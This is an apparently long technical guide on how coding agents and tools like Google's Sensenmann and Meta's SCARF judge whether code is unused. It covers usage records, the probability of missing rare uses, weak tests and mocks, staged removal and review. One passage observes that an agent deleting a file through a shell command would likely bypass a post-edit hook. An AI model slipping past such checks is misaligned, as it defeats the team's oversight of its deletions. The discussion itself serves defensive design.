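Scythe scans the source files and creates an empty file for each marker it hasn't seen before. Whenever a marker runs, it updates the modification time of its file, so a developer can list how long ago each marker last ran. Feathers says the markers add almost no overhead, whereas measuring the coverage of a whole program in production would slow it down. But the modification time records only the latest run, so it doesn't show who called the function or how often.

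PHP developers call such markers tombstones. Packagist's *scheb / tombstone* describes a library for placing them by hand, and calls a tombstone a "vampire" if the code it marks turns out to be live. Gruber (2021), in *Dead code elimination for PHP using the Tombs extension*, used an extension that automatically marks every function and removes the marker when the function runs, so functions that are still marked are suspected of being unused. Gruber notes that the method works only if the program eventually follows all its code paths, and recommends checking whether the results are plausible before deleting anything.

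At Munich Re, a profiler similarly attached a hook to every method each time the system started and removed it after the first call, so later calls ran at normal speed. Eder and colleagues also had to match methods across 19 versions of the program. Otherwise, a renamed method would look like an old method that had stopped running and a new one with no history. They matched about 98% of methods from one version to the next. An agent checking a usage record should likewise look up the item's former names.

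Feathers's *To Kill Code* says that production coverage can't prove code is dead, but it can find code that runs once or twice a week in a system with millions of requests. The team can then decide whether it needs what that code does, or whether it can move the few users to another path. His *Strategic Code Deletion* recommends deleting unreachable and dead code as soon as someone detects it. It recommends disabling low-value code, which he uses markers to find, at its entry points instead.

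### Sensenmann at Google

Google's deletion system, Sensenmann, uses both the structure of the code and records of which programs ran. Norman explains that the company's build system contains a graph of how programs, libraries and tests depend on one another, and that each internal program logs its identity and the time whenever it runs.

The build graph is enough to show that no program includes a library, but it can't show whether anyone still runs a given program. For example, if a tool that was used once to move data to a new database stays in the repository, all its libraries stay too. If the log shows that nobody has run a program for a long time, Sensenmann proposes deleting it.

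Suppose the program main1 uses the library lib1, main2 uses lib2, and both programs use a third library, shared. The log shows that main1 is in active use and main2 last ran more than a year ago. Sensenmann marks main1 as live, and then marks lib1 and shared as live because main1 uses them. It then proposes deleting main2 and lib2 in a single change. This is ordinary reachability analysis, except that the starting points come from the run log.

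Sensenmann doesn't count test runs as use, because regular runs of lib2_test would prevent the otherwise unused lib2 from ever being deleted. But if it only ignored test runs, lib1_test would also look dead even though lib1 is live, because no program depends on a test.

Sensenmann therefore adds a dependency from each library back to its test, which creates a loop in the graph. Tarjan's algorithm, a standard method for finding such loops, treats everything in a loop as one group, and the whole group is live if anything live depends on any part of it. lib1_test stays because main1 uses lib1, and lib2_test is removed along with lib2.

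This requires knowing which library a test is for. Norman describes one test that compresses data, decompresses it and checks the result. It tests two libraries, so it should share a group with both. Another test checks a web server library and uses a URL encoder only as a helper, so the encoder should stay out of the group. The two cases look identical in the graph. Google encourages engineers to label helper libraries as test-only. Without such a label, it picks the library whose name is most similar to the test's.

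In 2023, Sensenmann was sending out more than 1,000 deletion proposals a week and had removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code. Norman doesn't report what share of proposals the engineers accepted, or how many would have removed something still in use. He says feedback was more often negative than positive, though some of the negative feedback may have come from people who disliked having an automatic system delete their code.

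Sensenmann works on whole programs and libraries. If the order service were one program in Google's repository, a single run would mark it and all its libraries as live, including any functions that nobody calls. This would also protect the tax report (f) if it were part of the service, but not if it were a separate program with its own run log.

### SCARF at Meta

SCARF analyzes individual functions, classes and variables. Meta uses its compilers to extract a graph of the references between these symbols, then adds usage data, such as logs of which web endpoints receive requests. Every day, SCARF looks for parts of the graph that nothing live can reach and generates changes to delete them. Meta's engineers also use SCARF to plan the order of deletions when they retire a product.

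Meta's example closely resembles the export function. A Python table links the address /photos/ to a class named PhotosController, and the language's rules alone can't determine whether anything uses that class. If production logs show that nobody requests /photos/, SCARF can delete the table entry and then the class. SCARF is then using the data to override a reference in the source as well as to add edges, so a gap in the log could lead it to delete a live page.

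SCARF also searches the text of Meta's code for an item's name and keeps the item if it finds a mention that the graph lacks. This protects functions that a program calls through a string, and database tables that code in another language refers to by name. Irrelevant mentions also lead SCARF to keep some unused items, but Meta considers it a more serious problem to mistake a used item for an unused one. The search would still miss a name that code assembles from parts, such as cancel_order.

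Earlier versions examined one symbol at a time and looked for symbols with no incoming references. They missed dead functions that called each other, because each still had a caller. Analysing the whole graph solved this and increased the dead code removed from one of Meta's largest codebases by nearly 50%.

By 2023, Meta's SCARF had deleted more than 100 million lines in over 370,000 change requests, or roughly 270 lines per request. Meta says this took five years, but one sentence in *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023), the research paper on SCARF, seems to attribute 104 million lines to the last year alone. The longer period is more plausible, because Meta's blog series uses "the last year" only for the data SCARF removed, not the code.

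Engineers review most of these changes, and Meta uses the mistakes they catch to improve the analysis. For some programming languages, Meta trusts the analysis enough to merge deletions without human review. Meta acknowledges that SCARF has sometimes handled dynamic references incorrectly and that some of the resulting wrong deletions reached production. It doesn't say how many, so the 370,000 change requests don't measure SCARF's accuracy.

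Meta counts how often production systems read each type of stored data and ignores reads by backup software, which copies everything whether or not anyone needs it. The order service's request log needs similar filtering. If a monitoring program requests /orders/export every night to check that the page works, the log will contain daily requests even if no person has wanted the spreadsheet for years.

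When both the code and the counters suggest that a type of data is unused, SCARF notifies the responsible team and, after a waiting period, blocks all reads and writes. Any program that still needs the data then gets an error before the data is deleted. After a second waiting period, SCARF deletes the data, even if the team hasn't replied to the notice.

Very light use doesn't settle whether code can be deleted. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) considers an endpoint that belongs to a closing product and still receives one request a day. That request stops SCARF from deleting the endpoint automatically, but an engineer can override this, because when to cut off the last users is a business decision. The same post argues that a feature for an event held every few years is usually not worth maintaining between events, since the company would rather build something new for the next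 one. That argument doesn't apply to the tax report, which the shop needs in much the same form every year.

Later publications add little about either system. Google appears to have published no newer description of Sensenmann. Chandratre and Datar cite the 2023 paper on SCARF, and *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (Mockus, Rigby and colleagues, 2025) mentions SCARF only briefly. The latter paper also describes a six-month effort in which one part of Meta made 193 changes to remove dead code. Changes to the affected files caused fewer outages in the three months afterwards than in the three months before. The paper reports a 90% decrease, but its proportions imply about 58%. Neither figure measures how often a removal itself caused an outage.

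Google's and Meta's systems rely on dependency graphs, usage records and fixed rules rather than a language-model agent, and both began years before coding agents were in wide use. Their results are therefore not evidence of how well an agent judges usage, but they do show what kinds of records a company can collect for an agent to use.

### How long to watch

The tax report (f) runs once a year, so the length of the record matters more than its detail. Suppose a job runs every P days and the agent has a record covering T days, with T shorter than P. If the recorded period starts at a random point, the chance that it contains no run is

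1 − T/P.

A job that produces a report once a year has about a 75% chance (1 − 90/365) of not appearing in a 90-day record, even though the report is in regular use.

In practice, the period an agent checks doesn't start at random. If the report runs every January and a developer asks for a cleanup in October, the previous 90 days will contain no runs. An agent that checks the previous 90 days every day is sure to misjudge the report eventually, because it will appear unused on about 275 days of every year.

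An empty 90-day record is also weak evidence that the report is abandoned. Suppose the agent initially considers the report equally likely to be abandoned or to run once a year. An abandoned report always leaves the record empty, and a yearly one does so with probability 0.753. The empty record therefore raises the chance that the report is abandoned only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.753), or about 57%.

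Many items have no fixed schedule. A support employee might need a particular script about once a year, but at no predictable time. Let r be the average number of uses per year and T the length of the record in years. If we divide the record into n short intervals, each contains a use with a probability of about rT/n, and the chance that all of them are empty is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

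e^(−rT).

| Length of record | Job with a fixed yearly date | Random use, once a year on average | Random use, once a month on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| 90 days | 75% | 78% | 5% |
| 180 days | 51% | 61% | 0.3% |
| 1 year | 0% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 2 years | 0% | 14% | Almost 0% |
| 3 years | 0% | 5% | Almost 0% |

The percentages are the chance that the record shows no use of a live item. A full year of records is enough to catch a job that runs on a fixed date each year, but it misses an item used at random times, once a year on average, more than a third of the time. To reduce that risk to 5%, the record has to be about three times as long as the average interval between uses, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

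The formula assumes that uses are independent and equally likely at any time of year. If the shop runs a gift-card report ten times every December and at no other time, setting r to 10 gives a risk of about 8% for a 90-day record, but a record from June to August is certain to miss every run. For seasonal work, an agent should check that the record includes the season, whatever the average rate.

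The agent should keep the annual tax report. The scheduler's configuration, if the agent can read it, would show whether the report is still due to run. Otherwise, the agent needs at least 13 months of production records, because the date may shift. If the report ran on 5 January one year and 20 January the next, 380 days passed between the runs, and a rule that deletes anything idle for a year would have removed it about two weeks before the second run. If the company keeps its logs for only 90 days, the agent should ask whoever files the taxes whether they still need the report.

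### Live code with no record

Recovery code may go years without running and still be necessary. If a function restores orders after a database failure, and such failures happen once every five years on average, the record would have to cover about 15 years to reduce the chance of missing every run to 5%. Mockus and colleagues list among the risks of removing dead code at Meta that code that appears dead may be used in an emergency. They also list unfinished work, which has no record because it hasn't been released.

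Waiting longer is not practical for recovery code, so the agent has to consider what the code is for. Eder and colleagues suggest filtering exception handlers out of the list of unused methods. An agent could also filter out functions that restore backups, retry failed payments or migrate old data, and let a person decide whether to remove them.

Google keeps a blocklist of items that Sensenmann must not propose for deletion, partly because some programs run where nobody collects logs, according to Norman. Programs that exist only as examples of how to use a library are another exception. SCARF treats an item as ready for automatic deletion if it finds no usage metrics for it, so the result depends on whether Meta has measured every relevant kind of use.

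The invoice helper (d) shows why a marker may not help. If the agent adds one to format_invoice_number, the accounting program won't run it until someone installs the new version. Even then, the marker may write its result to a folder on the accounting server that nobody checks. An empty record from the order service's servers therefore doesn't show whether the accounting program uses the function.

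Logging can also fail. The recording at Munich Re lasted from November 2008 to February 2011, long enough to include at least two runs of any yearly job, but technical errors left two gaps. If g is the probability that the records don't cover an item's use at all, the chance of finding no record of a live item is

g + (1 − g)e^(−rT).

With g = 0.05, the chance never falls below 5%, however long the record is. An agent can reduce g by checking the same log for a function it knows is in use. For example, if place_order is also missing from the log on a day when customers placed orders, the log is broken or covers the wrong server.

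Because of these gaps, one team described on Habr required more than an absence of production use before removing code. It also required that no supported workflow needed the code, that no documented compatibility promise covered it, and that removing it didn't change the recorded behaviour of supported workflows.

### What an agent needs from the records

Coding agents usually work with a copy of the repository and don't have access to production logs, which may contain customers' names and addresses. yunjeongiya's *I Used an AI Agent to Delete 5,000 Lines of Dead Code* describes a typical cleanup based on searches and builds. In about two hours, the agent scanned 1,574 files, found about 356 items of dead code and deleted 5,156 lines. The build caught two false positives, but it couldn't have caught the deletion of code used only through a string or from outside the project.

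Companies can give agents more than this. DoorDash, for example, lets its agent look up live flag values. Meta (2026) describes agents that find and fix performance problems on its systems through a standard interface to its tools. These agents are meant to save computing power, not to delete unused code, but a cleanup agent could receive usage data through a similar interface.

The agent wouldn't need the raw logs. For each item, a summary could give the date of the last known use, the date recording began, and the servers and programs the record covers. The summary needs the last two facts because "no recorded use" could otherwise mean two years of complete data or one quiet weekend on one of eight servers.

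If no such summary exists, an agent that suspects an item is unused can propose adding a marker instead of deleting the item. For the tax report, a marker added in October would record a use in January. If an item really is abandoned, the team would have to wait more than a year before they could rule out a yearly job from the empty record, but keeping a few unused functions for that long usually does little harm.

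## Testing, staging and undoing a removal

After deleting an item, a coding agent usually checks the result by building the program and running its tests. A successful build shows that the compiler could resolve the names it checks, in the version it was building. A Go or Java compiler would catch an ordinary call to a deleted function, but a Python build would catch very little, because Python looks up most names only when a line runs. Passing tests show that the program still gives the results the remaining tests check for, on the inputs they use. Neither shows that the deleted item was unused, and a deletion weakens the tests in ways that other edits don't.

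### Tests that disappear with the code

A function usually has its own tests, which fail once the function is gone. The agent then deletes them too, and the suite passes. If the only test of the order service's tax report (f) checked the total for a sample year, the agent would delete that test in the same change as the report.

That test would fail whether or not the shop needs the report, so its failure isn't evidence either way. But if a test of place_order fails after the agent deletes a formatting function, place_order still needs that function. The agent should therefore delete only the code at first, run the complete old suite and explain each failure before it changes any test. As a rough check, a reviewer can count the tests. If the suite had 400 tests before the cleanup and has 388 afterwards, each of the 12 missing tests should belong to something on the list of deleted items.

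### Substitutes that hide missing parts

Many tests replace part of a program with a mock, an artificial object that accepts calls and records them. Developers use mocks to avoid contacting a real database or payment company during a test. The order service calls cancel_order by a name it assembles at run time, and a test of that code might look like this:

```python
def handle(order, action):
    getattr(order, action + "_order")()

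def test_cancel():
    order = Mock()
    handle(order, "cancel")
    order.cancel_order.assert_called_once()
```

If an agent deletes cancel_order from the real Order class, a test that uses a Mock in place of Order still passes, because Mock supplies any method the code calls. The documentation for *unittest.mock*, Python's standard mocking library, warns that "your tests can all pass even though your code is broken." The Python Basics Tutorial calls the growing mismatch between a mock and the real object "mock drift".

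Replacing `Mock()` with `create_autospec(Order, instance=True)` fixes this test. The mock then has only the methods that `Order` has, so the test fails if `cancel_order` is missing from `Order`. This technique, called autospeccing, misses attributes that an object creates at runtime, and it doesn't check what a method does. Python's documentation recommends also using integration tests, which run the real parts together.

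Agents seem to write more tests of this kind than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The study identified mocks by words such as "mock" and "stub" in the code, and a manual check of 100 commits found that this method was right for 94. The study didn't measure whether the mocks hid any faults. Agents may also have worked on newer projects or code with more outside connections, which would need more mocks whoever wrote the tests.

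### Coverage of lines that no longer exist

Coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Reviewers often see a separate figure for the lines a change affects. Google calls it delta coverage, and Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, define it as

covered lines that the change added or modified / all lines that the change added or modified.

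Delta coverage, the share of changed lines that tests run, doesn't count deleted lines. If a cleanup deletes 200 lines and edits four others, and the tests run those four, delta coverage is 100%. DoorDash's requirement that tests run 95% of changed lines also can't apply to deleted ones.

Coverage of the whole file can make a wrong deletion look like an improvement. Suppose a file has 100 lines and the tests run 60 of them. Deleting 20 lines that no test runs raises coverage from 60% to 75%, even if the program needs those lines to calculate sales tax. The useful measurement is the coverage of the lines to be deleted, taken before the deletion. If no test ran them, passing tests afterwards are no evidence that the deletion was safe.

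### How often tests miss a deletion

Researchers measure the strength of a test suite by damaging a program on purpose and counting how often a test fails. This is called mutation testing, and one common form of damage is to delete code.

Petrović and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function that creates a buffer, copies some content into it and returns it. The test checks only that the function returns a buffer. If someone deletes the line that copies the content, the test runs every remaining line and still passes. Google's system made 11.5 million such deletions in code that developers had just changed and that tests ran, and no test failed in 12.7% of cases.

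That figure excludes some of the deletions that tests are worst at detecting. Google's system skips logging, timeouts and configuration flags because developers rarely found it useful to test them. It also skips caches, since a program without its cache gives the same answers more slowly. Deleting the worker setting (e) also slows the program without changing its answers.

Tests can also miss the deletion of a method's whole body. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018), Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues deleted the bodies of 28,808 methods that ran during the tests of 21 Java projects. For 2,540 of them (9%), every test still passed. The share ranged from 1% in two small libraries for reading command-line options to 46% in a library for scientific images. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites a similar result from 19 other open-source projects, where the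 median was 10.1%.

The causes were often small flaws in the tests. One class in Apache Commons IO copies everything it receives to two outputs, and its test compared the two outputs with each other. When the researchers emptied the copying method, both outputs were empty, so the test still passed. In Amazon's software kit for Java, a test had its check inside a substitute network connection, so the check never ran once the researchers emptied the method that should have used the connection. However, the projects' developers thought more testing was worthwhile for only 30 of 101 methods whose deletion went undetected.

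The share is lower for single statements. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2024), in *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, deleted statements one at a time in 27 Java projects. Of the 50,178 statements that tests ran, 722 (1.4%) could be deleted without a test failing. About 80% of the statements that tests ran came from one mathematics library with unusually thorough tests, and without it the share is 4.7%. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2026), in *Where Tests Fall Short*, found almost the same share in 30 classes from six other projects.

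| Study | Deleted code, all of it run by tests | Deletions | No test failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrović and colleagues | Statements and blocks in recent changes at Google | 11.5 million | 12.7% |
| Vera-Pérez and colleagues | Bodies of methods in 21 Java projects | 28,808 | 9% |
| Maton and colleagues | Single statements in 27 Java projects | 50,178 | 1.4% |
| Maton and colleagues | Single statements in 30 Java classes | 1,480 | 5% |

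A cleanup deletes many statements together, which may be harder to detect. On the same 30 classes, *Where Tests Fall Short* also used a tool that keeps deleting lines as long as the test results stay the same. By this method, 39% of the statements that ran were not needed to pass the tests. More than half of these were in one class, which loads long tables of characters that the tests hardly check. Without that class, the share is about 24%.

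These percentages cover only code that the tests run, and in most projects the code they don't run is the larger problem. In the 2024 study, tests left 12% of statements unexecuted in four well-known Apache libraries and 69% in 23 projects chosen at random. The unprotected share of all statements, which also includes those that ran but could be removed without a test failure, was about 13% in the Apache libraries and about 70% in the random projects. One project supplied nearly half of the random group's statements, but without it the unprotected share is still about 64%.

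These figures show how much an agent can learn from a passing suite. Suppose a share q of the items on its list are live, and the tests pass with probability s after it deletes a live item. If the tests always pass after it deletes an unused item, the chance that an item is live although the tests passed is

qs / (qs + 1 − q).

With q = 10%, the chance falls to 1.4% if s is 13%, but only to 7.2% if s is 70%. For the worker setting, s is 100% and the chance stays at 10%. For an agent's deletions, s is probably higher than measured, because the researchers deleted ordinary code, while an agent deletes code that looks unused. Such code is less likely to have tests that exercise it the way its real users do.

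### A staged removal

Since the tests can't establish whether something is unused, a careful removal spreads the decision over several steps, each of which either adds evidence or makes a mistake easier to correct.

1. State the evidence for each item. "No mention of export_orders in the service's source files, but no access to server scripts or other repositories" tells a reviewer much more than "unused".
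2. Check the sources that suit the kind of item. For a function these include strings, templates and framework rules, for a package scripts and configuration files, for a flag the flag server, and for a setting the start scripts. Anything published needs a search of other repositories.
3. Put the removal in a pull request of its own. If it shares a commit with a bug fix, undoing the removal will also undo the fix.
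4. Make a trial deletion in a separate branch, run all the old tests and explain every failure.
5. Disable the item before deleting it. The team can pause a scheduled job or have a web page return a message that says whom to contact. Turning it back on then takes a minute.
6. Wait for a period that matches the item's expected use. That means roughly three months for something people use about once a month, and at least 13 months for a yearly job.
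7. Delete in small batches, and build and test after each one.
8. Monitor what the program produces as well as its errors. If receipts stop going out, the error log may stay empty while the number of receipts per day drops to zero.

*Codex CLI for Dead Code Detection and Dependency Pruning* proposes batches of ten files. One reason to keep batches small is that they fail less often. If each deletion has a 2% chance of breaking a test, independently of the others, a batch of b deletions fails with probability 1 − 0.98ᵇ, which is 18% for 10 deletions and 64% for 50. An agent that reverts every failed batch throws away much more good work when the batches are large. If only one deletion in a batch of 50 is at fault, the agent can find it in about six runs by testing half the batch, then half of the half that fails, and so on. A limit on the number of files can also cause needless failures by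 separating connected items, which the agent should keep together. For example, if round_price is deleted in an earlier batch than old_discount, which calls it, the earlier batch may fail although both functions are dead.

Most of these steps are based on engineering practice and reasoning, not on controlled comparisons, and the full sequence would be wasteful for a small private helper. If a function in a Go program has no callers in any build, nothing outside can import it, and the project doesn't use reflection, the agent can delete it without first disabling it and waiting, because those two steps are for items that may have users the agent can't see.

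### Switching something off to see who complains

When system administrators have no better way to find an item's users, they use the fifth and sixth steps as a "scream test". They switch off an old server or shared folder, wait for someone to complain, and remove it if nobody does. Google's planned outages and Meta's practice of blocking access to data for a period before deleting it follow the same idea.

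A scream test can reveal users who don't appear in any log or repository. It also shows whether they miss the item, since someone who opens a report out of habit may not miss it. But the test works by causing a failure, so a usage marker is better wherever one can be added to the item and the team will see its results.

The method depends on somebody noticing the failure, connecting it with the switch and telling the right team. It is therefore unsuitable for backups or for the gift notes in the order service's messages, whose absence nobody may notice. Suppose people use an item r times a year on average, at random times, and complain to the right team about a share c of the failures. The chance of hearing nothing during an outage of T years is

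e^(−crT).

If people use an item once a month and complain half the time when they find it missing, a one-week outage produces no complaints 89% of the time. The item would have to stay off for six months to reduce that to 5%.

A short, well-timed outage is usually more practical than a long one. An hour without the export page on the day the accountants close the month is more informative than a week without it in August. The team should announce the outage, have the error message name a contact, and keep someone ready to switch the item back on. Disabling an item to see who complains, known as a scream test, is a bad idea for anything that handles payments, security or recovery, where one failure may cost more than years of maintenance. A coding agent shouldn't start a scream test by itself either, because it usually finishes its work within minutes and the complaint may arrive weeks later.

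### Protected lists and review

A team that knows about a hidden use can record it in the agent's instructions. The sample AGENTS.md file in *Codex CLI for Dead Code Detection and Dependency Pruning* forbids the agent to remove anything that is exported from a folder of public functions or marked as public in a comment, or any file that another program generates. The article claims that such rules "override the agent's own judgement" but offers no evidence.

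Adding one sentence stopped Codex CLI from rewriting working code to match outdated instruction files, so the wording of such files clearly affects what an agent does. But that experiment doesn't show how often an agent keeps a protected item when its own search suggests the item is unused.

Software can enforce a rule more reliably than an instruction in a file. The same article describes a hook, a script that runs after Codex edits a file and returns any errors so that Codex can reconsider. The suggested script checks for new type errors and linter warnings, so it would not flag the deletion of ORDER_WORKERS. It also runs after only one kind of edit, so an agent that deleted a file with a shell command would probably bypass it. It is safer to have the code-hosting site block the merge of any pull request that changes a protected path without the path owner's approval.

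In the article, Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can change the project's files but has no network access. This limits the damage it can do to other systems, but the agent also can't query the flag server, the package registry or the production logs, so someone has to supply that evidence beforehand.

Protected lists contain only the uses that somebody remembered, and they go out of date. Each entry should give a reason and a date so that a later reader can tell whether it still applies. An owner asked to review 40 deleted files and a passing test suite has little basis for approving the removal. The owner can answer a specific question, such as "Does anyone still file the January tax return with this report?", and a reply of "I don't know" is a reason to keep the report.

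### What version control restores

Git, the usual version control system, records every committed state of a project. Running `git revert` creates a new commit that undoes an earlier one, which restores the text of a deleted function within seconds. The function works again only after someone deploys the new version. If months have passed, the revert may conflict with later changes, or the restored function may call something that has since been renamed.

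| Deleted item | What the revert restores | What it leaves to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tax report (f) | The code | A missed deadline and any penalty |
| Import that registers send_receipt | The line | Receipts that customers never got, unless someone can send them from stored orders |
| Invoice helper (d) | The function in the next release | Accounting servers that still run the faulty release |
| Worker setting (e) | The line, once the service restarts | Orders that customers gave up on during the sale |
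| Password or backup file that nobody committed | Nothing | The file itself, if no other copy exists |

Agents tend to mistake files such as .env.old for clutter. Projects often leave these files out of Git on purpose, so the advice that everything is recoverable is wrong for them.

Restoring deleted code is seldom the slow part of fixing a failure. The failure lasts until someone notices it, traces it to the deletion, restores the code and deploys the fix. This might take an hour for the export function, but tracing the failure could take days for the worker setting. Putting each removal in its own pull request, with the item's name in the title, makes the deletion quicker to find.

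### Deleting freely or explaining first

Programmers disagree about how much they must understand before they delete something. Some argue for deleting freely, because the version history keeps a copy. Others cite Chesterton's fence, a principle from a 1929 book by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. He imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to remove it. Chesterton argued that the reformer may do so only after finding out why someone put it there.

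People who freely delete code point out that whoever wrote old code has often left without explaining it. If code can't be removed until someone can explain it, a project keeps its most confusing parts forever. Keeping them is also risky, as Knight Capital found. And if a deletion was wrong, a developer can restore the code.

Defenders of Chesterton's fence reply that version history helps only people who know what to look for. A new employee who needs a tax report won't search the history for it if they don't know it existed. Restoring the code also doesn't undo what happened while it was missing. Their opponents can answer that an explanation is sometimes impossible to find, and that failing to find one after a thorough search is some evidence that the item has no purpose.

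The argument for deleting freely is strong when a mistake would quickly cause an obvious failure and restoring the code would repair all the damage, and weak otherwise. Disabling an item before deleting it is a workable compromise, because the team can learn what it was for while it is still easy to restore.

Coding agents make it easier to follow Chesterton's rule. In a few minutes, an agent can read the commit that introduced a function, the discussion around it and the later changes, which a busy developer might skip. But a language model can also produce a plausible purpose for almost any piece of code. An explanation should therefore count only if it refers to something a reviewer can check, such as a commit message or a caller, which rules out "probably left over from an earlier version". "Added in 2019 for a supplier whose contract has ended" would count if the agent links the commit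 and someone confirms that the contract has ended.

### When the risk is worth taking

The decision also depends on what a mistake would cost. Let B be the benefit of removing an item, C the cost if the removal breaks something, and p the probability that it does. Removal pays on average if

B > pC, or equivalently p < B/C.

Suppose removing a function saves $50 in maintenance and a failure would cost $20,000. The removal pays only if p, the probability that it causes a failure, is below 50/20,000, or 0.25%. At 0.25%, 400 such removals would save $20,000 and cause one failure on average, which would cancel the saving.

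Few agents can reach 0.25% by testing alone. If 10% of the items on a list are live, then by the formula for a passing suite, the tests would have to catch nearly 98% of wrong deletions. Reducing C is often easier. If the team disables the function first and can restore it within minutes, a failure might cost $500, and the removal would be worth making at any p below 10%.

The tax report (f) and the export function (a) show how much C matters. The amounts are invented, but the probabilities follow from the earlier calculations about production records. Each removal saves $50.

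A missing tax report could cost the shop $20,000 in penalties and hurried accounting work. If the agent starts from even odds that the report is live, an empty 90-day record still leaves a 43% chance that it is. Removing the report would then save $50 at an expected loss of about $8,600. A complete 13-month record would lower the risk, but with a 5% chance that the log doesn't cover the report at all, the chance that the report is live would still be nearly 5%. That is about 19 times the 0.25% limit at which the expected loss equals the saving. The agent should keep the report and ask whoever files the taxes whether it is needed, since asking costs only a few dollars and can settle the question.

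If the export function were missing, the person who requested the spreadsheet would see an error and could have the function back the same day. If a mistaken removal costs $200, removal is worthwhile at any p below 25%. Suppose the agent again starts from even odds, this time between an abandoned page and one that people use about once a month. An empty 90-day request log reduces p to about 5%, so the agent can propose disabling the page and then removing it. If people use a live export only about once a year, the same log leaves p at about 44%, and the agent should wait or ask. In either case the owner decides, because the routing table shows that the page still works, and only the shop knows whether it wants to keep offering it.

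The rule depends on p, which an agent rarely knows, and on C, which is also uncertain. A small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else in the calculation. The rule also compares removing the item now with never removing it, although the team can usually wait and decide later with better evidence. The rule is most useful for recognising the clear cases, in which p is far above or far below the limit.

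An agent can delete an item in a separate pull request if someone asked for the cleanup, the evidence covers every kind of user the item could have, and a mistake would be obvious and easy to reverse. It should ask first when a particular person can supply a missing fact, such as a flag's production value or the date of the next tax return. It should report the item without deleting it when nobody asked for a removal, when the possible users are in places the agent can't search, or when the agent runs on a schedule and nobody is there to answer. *Codex CLI for Dead Code Detection and Dependency Pruning* describes a scheduled setup in which Codex examines the project every Monday with read-only access and publishes a list of candidates. A person has to start the workflow that deletes them.
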